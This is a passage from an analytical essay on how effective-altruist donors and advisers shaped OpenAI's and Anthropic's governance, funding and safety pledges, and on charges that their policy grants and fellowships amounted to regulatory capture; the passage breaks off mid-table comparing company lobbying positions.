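At the end of its explanation, Open Philanthropy disclosed some personal ties. Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, both researchers at OpenAI, were technical advisers to Open Philanthropy and lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela.

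These ties matter because Open Philanthropy had relied largely on its technical advisers when it picked out OpenAI and DeepMind, and at least two of those advisers worked for OpenAI, which received the grant. Later events suggest they were right about OpenAI's importance, and Open Philanthropy also consulted other AI laboratories and safety organisations before it decided. But advisers who shared a house with the new director could not give an independent opinion of the grant.

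### What OpenAI got in return

A month later the blogger Benjamin Ross Hoffman attacked the deal, arguing in *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive* (2017) that the seat had cost a lot. Some people thought it was cheap, because $30 million was only 3 percent of the $1 billion that OpenAI's founders had announced. Hoffman reasoned that if OpenAI hardly needed the money, it must have wanted something else, most obviously Open Philanthropy's endorsement. Open Philanthropy in turn gained a say in a famous laboratory, so each lent the other credibility.

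Hoffman thought OpenAI was increasing the risk from AI, and he worried that Open Philanthropy's grants might mislead people who had not yet thought much about AI safety. A year later, such a person might look for somewhere to give money and see that Open Philanthropy, the donor effective altruists trusted most, had funded both OpenAI and MIRI. They could easily take this for a consensus that both organisations reduced the risk.

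Hoffman's readers raised several objections. One pointed out that OpenAI already had famous founders and all the recruits it wanted, so an endorsement was worth little to it. Another noted that OpenAI's $1 billion was a pledge rather than money in hand, so $30 million might be a large share of what it could actually spend. Hoffman replied that this would make things worse, because a large grant would have helped to expand an organisation he considered dangerous, while a small one would mainly have given OpenAI an endorsement.

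OpenAI said in 2024 that its nonprofit had raised less than $45 million from Musk and more than $90 million from all other donors. Open Philanthropy's grant was therefore about a fifth of the total, and at least two-thirds as much as Musk gave. Hoffman was wrong to assume, in his original argument, that the money hardly mattered to OpenAI. His reply to the objection still holds, but only for people who agree with him that a larger OpenAI was bad.

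The debate started again in 2023, after ChatGPT set off a race between companies. Karnofsky told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that faster progress was bad because it left less time to prepare, but that this was not the only consideration. He thought that if OpenAI had not existed, some other company would probably have done similar work with less interest in the risks.

A defender who had gone over the grant with Karnofsky argued that OpenAI would have existed without it. This is clearly true, since OpenAI was already more than a year old. The defender thought that without the grant, OpenAI would probably have raised money from investors and created its for-profit arm sooner. If so, the grant delayed its move to become more commercial. A critic answered that AI research is a gamble and more money buys more attempts, so with less money OpenAI might not have produced the results that persuaded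 Microsoft to invest $1 billion in 2019. Nobody has enough evidence to decide between these accounts.

The same defender said that it is hard to show what a board would have done without a particular member, and that the law might prevent people from sharing what they knew. This is fair, since directors persuade each other in private, and a colleague who changes her mind might have done so anyway. According to one second-hand account, staff at Open Philanthropy thought the seat had led to good changes, but they had signed agreements not to describe them.

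But this difficulty also counts against the grant. Open Philanthropy had planned to ask, before any renewal, whether the partnership had produced "concrete differences in OpenAI's activities". If outsiders cannot check the answer, they have to trust Open Philanthropy's judgement of its own largest grant in the field.

Karnofsky stayed on the board until 2021, when his wife and brother-in-law started a competing company. During his time on the board, OpenAI adopted its Charter, which promised to help a careful rival. It also created a for-profit arm, an idea he had reportedly disliked when Altman discussed it in 2017. He may have won important concessions, such as the limit on investors' returns, or he may have won none. Helen Toner, who had once worked for Open Philanthropy, joined the board in September 2021.

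### Five days in November 2023

Three directors left OpenAI's board in 2023, and by that autumn it had six members. Semafor's *The AI industry turns against its favorite philosophy* (2023) described the ties that several of the remaining members had to effective altruism, which varied a good deal in strength.

| Director | Position | Connection with EA | After the crisis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sam Altman | Chief executive | Knew people in it | Chief executive again |
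| Greg Brockman | President and chair of the board | None known | President again, but off the board |
| Ilya Sutskever | Chief scientist | Broadly sympathetic to its views on AI | Left the board, then the company |
| Adam D'Angelo | Head of the website Quora | Worked with Moskovitz at Facebook and sat on the board of his software company | Stayed on the board |
| Helen Toner | Strategy director of a Georgetown University think tank | Former Open Philanthropy employee whose think tank it funded | Left the board |
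| Tasha McCauley | Technology entrepreneur | Director of Effective Ventures, one of the movement's main charities | Left the board |

Sutskever started the process that led to Altman's dismissal. He testified in October 2025 for Musk's lawsuit (*Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*) that he had considered removing Altman for at least a year, but thought it impossible until most of the board was "not obviously friendly with Sam". The departures in 2023 gave him that majority.

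In October 2023 Toner published a paper that, as Sutskever remembered it, criticised OpenAI and praised Anthropic. He thought this was close to "obviously inappropriate" for a director and told Altman so. At one point he supported removing her from the board. A few weeks later he and Toner both voted to remove Altman.

D'Angelo, Toner and McCauley, the directors who did not work for the company, had asked Sutskever for evidence. He sent them a 52-page memo in a disappearing email. The memo began by accusing Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying". Sutskever did not send it to Altman because he thought Altman would find a way to stop the discussions.

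On Friday 17 November the four directors dismissed Altman and removed Brockman as chair. In a public statement, they justified the dismissal by saying that Altman "was not consistently candid" with the board, but they gave no examples. Brockman resigned that evening, and Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, became interim chief executive. On Saturday another executive told the staff that the decision had nothing to do with financial misconduct or the company's safety practices.

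That weekend the board also considered a merger. Sutskever testified that Anthropic's leaders proposed to combine the two companies and take over the leadership, though he did not know which side had approached the other first. He was very unhappy about it. The other directors were more open to it, and he remembered Toner as the most supportive. Anthropic then raised practical obstacles, and the talks ended almost at once.

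On Sunday night the board replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video site Twitch. Shear wrote that the board had not dismissed Altman over any specific disagreement about safety. Microsoft, which had invested $13 billion in OpenAI, offered jobs to Altman, Brockman and anyone who wanted to follow them. On Monday more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to accept unless the board resigned. Sutskever also signed it, and he testified at the trial that he had wanted to keep the company from being destroyed.

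The employees may have been loyal to Altman, or angry that the board gave them no explanation. They also had money at stake, because OpenAI was preparing to let them sell shares at a price that valued the company at about $86 billion. The shares would have been worth much less if the staff left. Late on Tuesday the two sides agreed that Altman would return under a new board of D'Angelo, the software executive Bret Taylor and the economist Larry Summers.

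### Ideology or lost trust?

Semafor published its article on the Tuesday, before anyone knew how the crisis would end. Its writer thought effective altruists were "more effective on message boards than in boardrooms", and cited an early report that the directors had not consulted lawyers or communications experts. Jaan Tallinn told her that the crisis exposed "the fragility of voluntary EA-motivated governance schemes". Two months earlier, OpenAI had told a journalist that none of its directors were effective altruists.

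This explanation does not separate the decision to dismiss Altman from the way the board carried it out. The evidence that EA caused the decision is weak. D'Angelo's ties to the movement came mainly through business with Moskovitz, and he kept his seat when Altman returned, which would be odd if the new board was meant to remove EA's influence.

The directors said they could no longer believe what Altman told them, and the 2026 trial gave their account a lot of support. Toner described a pattern of behaviour involving Altman's honesty and his resistance to oversight (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026, *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’*). McCauley spoke of "repeated crisis events" and a dishonest culture that others in the company had begun to copy (The Mendocino Voice, 2026).

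People with weaker or no ties to the movement gave similar evidence. Murati testified that Altman had falsely told her OpenAI's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip an internal safety review, which Harrison Dupré's *Under Threat of Perjury* (2026) calls perhaps the most striking part of her evidence. Shivon Zilis, a former director, said the board had expressed "extreme concern" that OpenAI released ChatGPT without any communication with the board, according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026). Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026) reported that Sutskever stood by the accusations in his memo.

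Altman denied being dishonest, and there are reasons to be careful with the testimony. Musk's lawyers chose much of it to damage Altman. Zilis works for one of Musk's companies and has four children with Musk. Murati supplied most or all of the memo's screenshots, so her evidence and Sutskever's overlap more than they seem to. Sutskever admitted that he had believed what she told him without checking it with the others involved, and said he had since learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge".

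Still, neither of them had an obvious motive to invent the charges. Murati said she had wanted Altman to remain chief executive and had pressed the directors for a better justification. Sutskever still owned a stake in OpenAI and believed the company was probably paying for his lawyer. A law firm hired by the new board reported in March 2024 that trust had broken down between Altman and the old directors, but that his conduct had not required them to dismiss him and they had not acted out of concern about product safety. Lost trust is therefore the better explanation of the decision.

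The movement's ideas may have had more effect on what the directors were willing to risk. Sutskever recalled that when executives told the directors that OpenAI would be destroyed without Altman, and that this would be inconsistent with its mission, Toner replied that destroying the company would be consistent with it. Sutskever could imagine extreme cases in which she would be right, but thought she was definitely wrong in this case.

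Someone who believes a careless company could cause human extinction will more easily accept the end of that company. But Toner could have reached her view without effective altruism, because OpenAI's founders had made the board responsible for a mission to benefit humanity, and OpenAI's Charter already described circumstances in which it would stop competing.

At the deposition, OpenAI's lawyer traced links from Toner to Open Philanthropy, then to Karnofsky and, through his marriage, to Anthropic. The links are real, and directors who discuss a merger with a rival run by a friend's family invite suspicion, but this does not show that Toner acted on Anthropic's behalf. The merger talks ended within a day or so because of practical obstacles, which would be unlikely if they were part of a plot to hand over OpenAI.

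Sutskever blamed the failure on the directors' inexperience with boards, which he thought had led them to rush. They had not secured the support of the executives, the staff or Microsoft, and they could not or would not explain their reasons in public. Directors with no interest in AI risk could have made the same mistakes.

According to California Insider, Altman later told a podcast that the board had the legal ability to fire him but "in practice it didn't quite work", which he called a kind of governance failure. ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates* quotes a description of Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, as instrumental in Altman's return and in choosing the new board. By that account, Microsoft, an investor with no board seat, had more influence over the board's membership than the directors did.

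Rosie Campbell, who worked on safety at OpenAI, testified that she was worried because the new directors lacked the safety experience of the old ones. In 2024 the company disbanded her team, which prepared for the risks of AGI, and another team that worked on keeping very capable systems under human control. She then left the company. On cross-examination, she agreed that commercial products needed huge amounts of computing power, but did not agree that the mission did.

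### Anthropic's first money

Dario Amodei left OpenAI at the end of 2020, and he and six former colleagues founded Anthropic early the next year. He has said they decided to pursue their own vision because arguing with someone else's is unproductive. Sutskever's memo gave a less idealistic account, in which Amodei had wanted to run all of OpenAI's research and have Brockman fired, and Altman had neither accepted nor rejected these terms. Sutskever thought the terms unfair, but as chief scientist he would have lost authority under them.

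Donors to effective altruism and AI safety provided most of Anthropic's early funding. In May 2021 Tallinn led a $124 million investment round, and Moskovitz also took part. Sam Bankman-Fried led a second round of $580 million in April 2022. His companies supplied $500 million of it, which was 71 percent of the total raised in the two rounds.

Bankman-Fried had little say over Anthropic. Amodei told the newsletter Big Technology in 2025 that he had seen enough warning signs to keep Bankman-Fried off the board and sell him non-voting shares. Open Philanthropy could follow the company more closely because its employee Luke Muehlhauser sat on the board until 2024.

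In 2024 FTX's administrators sold its stake of nearly 8 percent of Anthropic for about $1.3 billion to raise cash for FTX's creditors. Bankman-Fried had bought the stake partly because he cared about AI safety, but the administrators sold it to whoever offered the best price. The largest buyer, a company owned by the Abu Dhabi government's investment fund Mubadala, paid about $500 million. If the administrators had kept the stake until Anthropic went public, it would have been worth $45 billion even if later share issues had reduced it to 3 percent.

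### A trust that chooses directors

Anthropic's founders wanted some protection from their investors, and in 2023 they announced a Long-Term Benefit Trust. Anthropic describes it as an independent body of five people with no financial interest in the company. The trustees can appoint and remove a growing share of the company's directors, eventually a majority. They serve one-year terms and elect their own successors.

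According to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), before Anthropic went public, shareholders chose three of its seven directors and the trust chose the other four. When the trust appointed Vas Narasimhan, the head of the drug company Novartis, Anthropic announced that the trust's appointees were now a majority. But by October 2026 one of the trust's seats was empty, which left three trust appointees and three directors chosen by shareholders. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, could break a tie, so he could outvote the trust's appointees if his sister and the investors' director supported him.

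Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document a company must file before selling shares to the public, set out a new arrangement that October. The trust has a special share that lets it elect most of the board. The seven founders together control another special share, which carries 50.1 percent of the votes on most other matters, including the election of the remaining directors. Public shareholders get one vote per share but cannot outvote the founders on those matters.

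According to NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?*, the trust cannot dismiss Amodei directly. It would have to elect directors willing to dismiss him, or replace those who refused. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes that the founders can overrule the trust if the employees side with them. If that is right, the founders and employees would not need to threaten to resign, as OpenAI's employees did to bring back their chief executive. Outsiders can't check all the details, because the trust's founding agreement is not public.

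Anthropic's founders justify their control by saying they are "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission", according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*. Sutskever, who once helped negotiate who would control OpenAI, is less hopeful about leaders like these. He testified that the person who ends up in charge of AGI will most likely be very good at handling power, and that choosing between candidates will be like choosing between politicians.

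The trust was much closer to effective altruism at first than it is now. Its original members included Paul Christiano, who had lived in Karnofsky's house, and Zach Robinson, who ran the American arm of Effective Ventures. Buddy Shah, who now chairs the trust, had been a managing director of GiveWell. More recent appointees come from outside the movement. Anthropic presented Richard Fontaine as an expert on national security. In January, Anthropic (2026) announced the appointment of Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former judge who led a foreign policy institute.

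The board's committee on safety and risk consists of Narasimhan and Chris Liddell, who worked in Trump's first White House, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*. Both have run large organisations, unlike most of OpenAI's directors in 2023, and they may handle a crisis better. But neither made his career in AI. Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks like a body for good corporate governance rather than AI safety. Such a board might be quite good at noticing that a chief executive is misleading it, but less good at judging whether a model is too dangerous to train.

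### The race to the top

Anthropic's founders feared a race to build AGI, so they had to explain why they were joining one. Dario Amodei argues that Anthropic can start a "race to the top". If it publishes tests for dangerous abilities, and customers and recruits begin to prefer companies that do this, its rivals will have to introduce similar tests, even if their managers care only about profit. This can work only if Anthropic's models are good enough to worry its rivals.

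Anthropic had a working version of its chatbot Claude in the summer of 2022 but did not release it, partly to avoid setting off a race. OpenAI released ChatGPT that November and became the best-known AI company in the world.

The strategy worked better in 2023. That September, Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy, promising to pause if its models became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle. OpenAI published a comparable framework three months later, and Google DeepMind followed in May 2024. Competition was probably only part of the reason. The nonprofit now known as METR had developed the idea and was recommending it to the whole industry, and the British government had asked the leading companies for safety policies before its summit that November.

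In September 2026 Amodei called for the industry to pace its progress, and Anthropic committed to letting outside evaluators work inside the company. Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. This is the clearest case of a rival matching Anthropic, though so far OpenAI has only made the promise.

Tests and evaluators cost a company some money and may embarrass it, but unlike a pause, they do not stop it from building its next model. In February 2026 Anthropic removed the original pledge from its policy, and Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. Transformer quotes Karnofsky as arguing for helping companies "do more and more risk-reducing things that don't slow them down".

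The argument for the change is that a company that pauses alone lets less careful rivals take the lead. This is a serious argument, but it could have been made just as well in 2023, when Anthropic made the pledge. The pledge was useful because it applied even when pausing would put the company at a disadvantage. If Anthropic will pause only when it is comfortably ahead, rivals close behind can expect it to keep going, and have less reason to stop themselves.

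By Mowshowitz's reading of Anthropic's share prospectus, the company will accept outside evaluators whether or not other companies do, but will slow down only if the rest of the industry does too. He also reports that Anthropic's core business plan is to use AI to improve AI, and that it expects to lose to its rivals if it fails at this. The company told investors that capability and safety reinforce each other. They often do, since customers want models that follow instructions, but a safety policy is needed for the cases where they conflict.

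The race to the top has spread practices that companies can adopt while they keep racing. It has not visibly slowed any of them, and Anthropic's arrival as a strong competitor very probably made the others hurry. Defenders can still argue that the race would have happened without Anthropic, and with worse practices. That is possible but can't be proved, and OpenAI's founders made the same claim about Google.

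### How close is Anthropic to effective altruism?

The Amodeis respond that they are not part of the movement. Daniela Amodei told *Wired* in 2025 that she was no expert on effective altruism, did not identify with the term and thought it rather outdated. Many people pointed out at the time that this was odd, since she is married to the co-founder of GiveWell.

Her colleagues have been more open about it. Ben Mann, another founder, published a blog post in 2019 titled "Why I now identify as an Effective Altruist". Jack Clark, also a founder, and Amanda Askell, who works on Claude's character, have signed the Giving What We Can pledge. Askell was once married to William MacAskill. Nearly 30 Anthropic employees, three of them recruiters, registered for an EA conference in San Francisco in early 2026. That was more than twice the combined number from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta's main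 AI laboratory, according to Transformer.

However, thirty people are only about 1 percent of the company, and most of those hired recently probably came for the work or the pay. Ties to effective altruism are strongest among the founders and their families. Since the founders also hold most of the votes, a count of employees understates how much the movement could influence Anthropic. Still, the movement's organisations may not be able to tell the founders what to do, because Open Philanthropy no longer has anyone on the board and its successor has much less money than the founders do.

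### What happened when money was at stake

The best test of these instruments is what happened when safety or oversight conflicted with a company's commercial interests.

| Instrument | Formal power | The conflict | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy's grant to OpenAI | Advice, one board seat and the prospect of renewal | OpenAI's need for far more capital | OpenAI created a for-profit arm before the grant had run out |
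| Seats on OpenAI's nonprofit board | Dismissing the chief executive | Staff and Microsoft wanted him back | He returned within five days, and most of those who dismissed him left the board |
| FTX's shares in Anthropic | None, as they had no votes | FTX's creditors needed cash | The administrators sold to the highest bidders |
| Anthropic's trust | Electing most of the board | Pausing could cost Anthropic its lead | Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause |

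Open Philanthropy's grant was too small to give it lasting influence over OpenAI. Microsoft's first investment, in 2019, was 33 times as large, and after that Open Philanthropy could not have changed much by threatening to withhold another $10 million a year. It may have had real influence in the first two years, when OpenAI was short of money, but they also had the least to disagree about then.

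The board had the strongest legal power of all and used it to remove Altman. The removal failed because a company like OpenAI depends mostly on staff who can leave and computers that belong to someone else. Directors of such a company need the support of the staff or the main investor before they act, and the old directors had the support of neither. They might have won more support from both if they had published Murati's evidence on the first day, although she did not want Altman to go.

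It is too early to judge the trust, because it has not publicly opposed the founders. It lacked a board majority for most of Anthropic's history. If any trustee objected to dropping the pledge, that did not prevent the change. The founders could also have kept the pledge without the trust's help, and chose not to. The trust protects the founders from investors, but it is not much use when the founders themselves decide that a promise has become too burdensome.

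Karnofsky has probably been most influential as an employee. On OpenAI's board he had one vote among several, and nobody can say what difference he made. At Anthropic he led the rewriting of its main safety policy. But that influence depends on his working for one of the competing AI companies, and part of his family's fortune comes from its success.

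## Influence on government and the charge of regulatory capture

Donors who want lasting limits on AI companies have good reason to spend money on influencing governments, because a company can drop its own promises, as Anthropic did with its pledge to pause, but still has to follow the law. Open Philanthropy began doing this on a large scale in 2019, when few politicians thought about AI. Its critics later argued that the rules its grantees wanted would protect the biggest AI companies from competition, and that some of the people paying for the policy advice had a stake in those companies.

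### From grants to the White House

In January 2019 Open Philanthropy gave Georgetown University $55 million over five years to start the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank. Its first director, Jason Matheny, had run the research agency of the American intelligence services. Open Philanthropy's *Georgetown University — Center for Security and Emerging Technology* (2019) said that governments would probably intervene more in AI as the technology advanced, and that the quality of the advice they got could matter a great deal. Open Philanthropy thought that people in national security were too concerned with staying ahead of other countries and not concerned enough about accidents.

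Open Philanthropy also listed its worries about the grant, including that CSET would draw attention to AI and bring on regulation too early, which might do harm. This counts against the claim that the money was meant from the start to produce rules that shield AI companies. The timing also counts against it, because Anthropic did not exist until 2021, although Open Philanthropy had already made its $30 million grant to OpenAI.

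Two more grants in 2021 brought Open Philanthropy's total for CSET to $101.9 million. (CSET gives the larger of the two as $42 million and Open Philanthropy as $38.9 million, but the total is above $100 million either way.)

Matheny joined the Biden White House in March 2021 and became head of the RAND Corporation, a much older and larger think tank, the following year. Open Philanthropy then gave RAND $5.5 million for a training programme and a research fund, and $10.5 million more in October 2023, according to Open Philanthropy's *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives* (2023). It also gave $14 million for work on biosecurity, and its *RAND Corporation Technology and Security Policy Center* records another $6 million. Matheny could decide how to spend all $36 million, so Open Philanthropy was backing him at least as much as RAND.

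It also paid to put people into government. In 2022 it spent nearly $3 million on the first class of what became the Horizon Institute for Public Service. Remco Zwetsloot, Horizon's director, had helped launch CSET. In The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?* (2023), he says that while hiring for CSET he kept meeting people who understood the technology but had no policy experience, and that he had few programmes to send them to. Horizon trains its fellows part-time for about ten weeks and introduces them to government offices and think tanks. It then pays them for a year or two, usually $105,000 a year. The Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970 lets nonprofits pay people who work in government.

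Horizon now has other donors. Grantable's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, which draws on tax filings, lists $30.1 million in grants to Horizon between 2022 and 2024. Good Ventures, the foundation of Moskovitz and Tuna, gave 39 percent of this. Another $14 million came through two organisations that pass on other donors' gifts, so the couple's or the movement's share could be higher.

By the summer of 2026 Horizon had more than 100 current and former fellows, according to Binghamton University's *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career* (2026). Founders Pledge's *Horizon Institute for Public Service* reports that everyone who had finished the fellowship when it was evaluated had stayed in policy or public service. Founders Pledge is not neutral, because it recommends Horizon to donors and is close to effective altruism. If the figure is right, a grant that pays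 for two years can influence who works in government long after it ends.

Matheny brought a CSET colleague, Ben Buchanan, into the White House. The conservative Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026) describes released documents about the arrangement, which used the same 1970 law. Georgetown kept paying Buchanan's salary, but the government reimbursed it every month, so Open Philanthropy was not funding his White House work.

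Buchanan helped design restrictions on selling advanced chips to China, and in 2025 Anthropic urged the Trump administration to keep them. Moskovitz was an early investor in Anthropic, so critics see a conflict of interest. Buchanan replied that he had followed every ethics rule and answered only to Biden and his senior staff. The first Trump administration had already restricted chip supplies to the Chinese company Huawei, so the policy also had backers with no connection to effective altruism.

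### RAND and the executive order

The best-documented link between an EA grant and a government rule involves Biden's executive order on AI of 30 October 2023. Section 4 required companies to tell the government when they trained a model using more than 10^26 operations, and to share the results of the model's safety tests.

Ted Cruz, the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee, collected the evidence of RAND's part in Biden's order in a letter to Matheny (Senate Commerce Committee, 2024). Days before Biden signed the order, Matheny had acknowledged that RAND was helping to draft it. Politico reported that RAND staff had supplied "substantial" written drafts, particularly for Section 4, but a RAND spokesperson described only initial recommendations for some provisions. Cruz added that the order included all six proposals that Jeff Alstott, a senior RAND researcher, had made to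 a Senate panel that September.

You would expect that overlap if RAND wrote the text. You might also expect it if Alstott had been discussing the same ideas with White House staff, because he had worked there with Matheny. But RAND did not deny contributing, so the open question is how much difference its contribution made.

Cruz's evidence doesn't support his conclusion that the order would protect established AI companies. The reporting threshold was higher than any publicly known model had reached at the time, so the duty to report would fall first on the richest companies. The order also had long sections on discrimination, privacy and workers, so RAND's involvement had not crowded out those subjects. Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office, less than 15 months after Biden signed it.

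The letter also has factual problems. Cruz called Open Philanthropy the "charitable arm" of Anthropic and OpenAI, though its money came mainly from Facebook shares. He also described Matheny as a member of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, but Matheny had stepped down in December 2023. His membership, which began earlier that year, had been a conflict of interest while RAND was advising on the order.

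### What Politico documented and what it inferred

In October 2023, Politico published *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*, the first of its several investigations of this network. Politico found Horizon fellows in the offices of Martin Heinrich, Mike Rounds and Todd Young, the three senators helping the majority leader, Chuck Schumer, with AI legislation. Senator Richard Blumenthal, who had proposed requiring AI companies to have a licence, had a fellow who came straight from OpenAI. Other fellows worked at the departments of Defense, State and Homeland Security and for two congressional committees.

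The reporters also found a 2022 document in which Open Philanthropy said that the fellowship would consider people who shared its interest in catastrophic risks, but that candidates did not need any particular worldview. Spokespeople for both organisations told Politico that they did not screen for beliefs about AI.

Alstott's conduct was harder to defend. In April 2023, the month of the first gift to RAND, he emailed a detailed plan for licensing advanced AI to members of the Omidyar Network, a group of policy organisations. He wrote that he had shown it to about 40 congressional staff, that it was not a RAND report, and that recipients should keep it off the public internet. RAND's spokesperson confirmed the email and said that the document was not yet final and that funders could not influence RAND's conclusions.

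Politico established who had paid the fellows and where the fellows worked. Its claims about the effects of this funding came mostly from critics it quoted. Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, predicted that licensing would entrench a few companies and that talk of extinction would distract Congress from bias, misinformation and privacy. These predictions were reasonable in 2023, but the article gives no example of a fellow who wrote a rule to suit Open Philanthropy or acted on its instructions. The offices of Heinrich and Blumenthal said the senators made their own decisions, and Young's office said its fellow mainly worked on biotechnology.

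Mike Levine, Open Philanthropy's spokesperson, argued that rules for the most powerful models would burden rich companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic and so help smaller ones. That is true as long as the threshold for which models are covered stays high. A licensing agency could lower it later, and established companies would have the lawyers and contacts to influence how it did so.

Some of the criticism applied even if no one had behaved badly. POGO, a group that monitors the US government, argues that fellows can create a conflict of interest if they work on issues that matter to their sponsor, and that even the appearance of one can damage public trust. Its congressional specialist, Tim Stretton, told Politico that such fellows should not draft laws in those areas. David Skaggs, a former congressman who had chaired the board of the congressional ethics office, wanted full disclosure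 of where the fellows came from.

Zwetsloot said that Horizon refuses money from donors who want particular policies, and that fellows and their hosts choose the work. One of the first fellows helped run a programme that sent out free COVID tests. Zwetsloot also said he would prefer Congress to have its own permanent experts, so that it did not need programmes like his.

Horizon is not unusual in Washington. The U.S. Senate's *Congressional Fellowships and Internships* (2026) lists it among many outside programmes, including one from the Geological Society of America. The nearest precedent involved Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google and a large investor in AI. *Playing Both Sides* (Winters, 2022) describes how his philanthropy indirectly paid people who worked in Biden's science office. These comparisons make Horizon look less like a plot, but they do not reduce its conflict of interest.

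A later Politico article, *DC vs. Silicon Valley*, relied more on what people in Washington thought of the newcomers. One biosecurity researcher called their arrival "an epic infiltration", and many others said that EA's donors wanted to distract the government from present harms. Several of these critics would not give their names because groups linked to the movement funded their organisations. Their anonymity makes their claims difficult to check, but their fear of criticising donors in public is also evidence of how much the donors' money matters.

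Nancy Connell, a biosecurity researcher at Rutgers, said on the record that her superiors at a Johns Hopkins centre had pushed researchers to work on catastrophic risks to win more grants from Open Philanthropy. The centre replied that it had worked on large biological threats long before its first grant in 2016.

Alexander Berger, Open Philanthropy's chief executive, wrote that focusing on catastrophe did not mean dismissing other research. He added that people had also called his organisation's work on pandemics speculative until COVID arrived. Samuel Hammond, an economist and ally of the movement, argued that its members were sincere and had simply seen the importance of AI before others did.

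The article also contains good evidence that the influence had limits. At a film screening in November 2023, someone from the Future of Life Institute pressed Congressman Ted Lieu to restrict open-source models, which anyone can download and modify. He would not commit and wondered aloud why so few people lobbied him about biased facial recognition. Rounds had two AI staffers whose pay came from Open Philanthropy and leading AI companies. He shared effective altruists' worry about AI-designed weapons but refused to slow American companies significantly.

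### Britain in 2023

The same ideas reached the British government with less resistance. In June 2023 Rishi Sunak's government appointed Ian Hogarth, a technology investor, to lead a £100 million taskforce on the most advanced AI. Two months earlier he had written in the Financial Times that companies should slow the race to "God-like AI". He had also invested in Anthropic, and he agreed to sell his personal holdings in companies that built advanced AI models. Paul Christiano, who had advised Open Philanthropy, joined the taskforce's advisory board. That autumn Politico wrote that researchers linked to effective altruism largely dominated Britain's work on advanced AI.

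Sunak hosted an international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park in November, and the taskforce became the AI Safety Institute, which tests new models. The movement's allies in Britain gained this public laboratory and a good deal of attention, but no new law, and Sunak said that Britain would not rush to regulate. The institute had to rely on companies to give it access voluntarily, and without legal powers it could not keep any company's competitors out of the market.

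### Bootleggers and Baptists

Regulatory capture occurs when rules made in the public's name come to serve the firms they govern. The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that companies often want regulation because it can keep new competitors out.

Bruce Yandle, another American economist, explained in 1983 how such rules win public support. His example was the ban on selling alcohol on Sundays in parts of the American South. Baptists supported the ban for moral reasons, which gave politicians a respectable reason to vote for it. Bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally, liked the ban because they made money when their legal competitors had to close for a day each week. The two groups did not need to meet or even know about each other.

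The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen applied this model to AI in a June 2023 essay. In his version, the Baptists are people who sincerely fear AI, and the bootleggers are chief executives who would profit if the government licensed a small cartel. He added that anyone who receives a salary or grants to spread panic about AI is probably a bootlegger too. His firm invests in many AI start-ups, which would have to compete with the cartel.

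That October, Andrew Ng, who had co-founded Google's main AI laboratory, told the Australian Financial Review that some large companies were stirring up fear of extinction to avoid competing with open-source AI. Ng runs a fund that starts AI companies. In 2024 he also joined the board of Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, so some of his interests now conflict.

Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, wrote on X that Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Dario Amodei were attempting "a regulatory capture of the AI industry". Meta's strategy at the time depended on releasing models that anyone could download. LeCun repeated the accusation against Anthropic in November 2025, shortly before he left Meta to start his own company.

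David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was Trump's chief adviser on AI, accused Anthropic in October 2025 of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He held it mainly responsible for a wave of state laws that he said were hurting start-ups. Amodei answered that start-ups were among Anthropic's most important customers, and that the company had supported a California bill exempting companies with annual revenue below $500 million. The New York Times reported in November that Sacks still had stakes in hundreds of companies with ties to AI.

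All four accusers stood to gain from lighter regulation, and the companies they accused might gain from some kinds of heavier regulation. The accusers' interests don't make the charge false, but they are a good reason to check it against what the companies did.

### The lobbying record

The charge holds only if a company wants the rule and the rule costs its rivals more than it costs the company. If compliance costs $5 million a year, that is 0.01 percent of revenue for a company with $50 billion in sales, but 10 percent for a start-up with $50 million. If the rule applies only to companies with more than $500 million in revenue, the start-up pays nothing and the smallest company covered pays about 1 percent of its revenue.

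Two California bills by state senator Scott Wiener are the best test of the charge of regulatory capture. SB 1047, from 2024, would have applied to models that cost more than $100 million to train. Their developers would have had to write and follow safety plans, allow outside audits and be able to shut the models down, and the state could have sued them over catastrophic harm. The legislature passed it, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. SB 53, which he signed in September 2025, is milder. It requires large developers to publish their safety policies and report serious incidents, and it protects employees who raise concerns.

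Federal pre-emption, in which a national law overrides state laws, is the other main test. In 2025 Republicans in Congress put a ten-year ban on state AI regulation in their budget bill, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it.

| Company | Public position in 2023 | SB 1047 (2024) | SB 53 (2025) | Federal pre-emption (2025) | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Altman asked the Senate for a licensing agency | Opposed | Did not endorse; asked California to accept compliance with federal or European rules instead | Asked for it | Altman backed Amodei's call to slow down |
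| Anthropic | Warned of catastrophic misuse; a co-founder criticised licensing | Asked for amendments, then said the benefits probably outweighed the costs | Endorsed | Opposed the ten-year ban | Amodei called for a coordinated slowdown |
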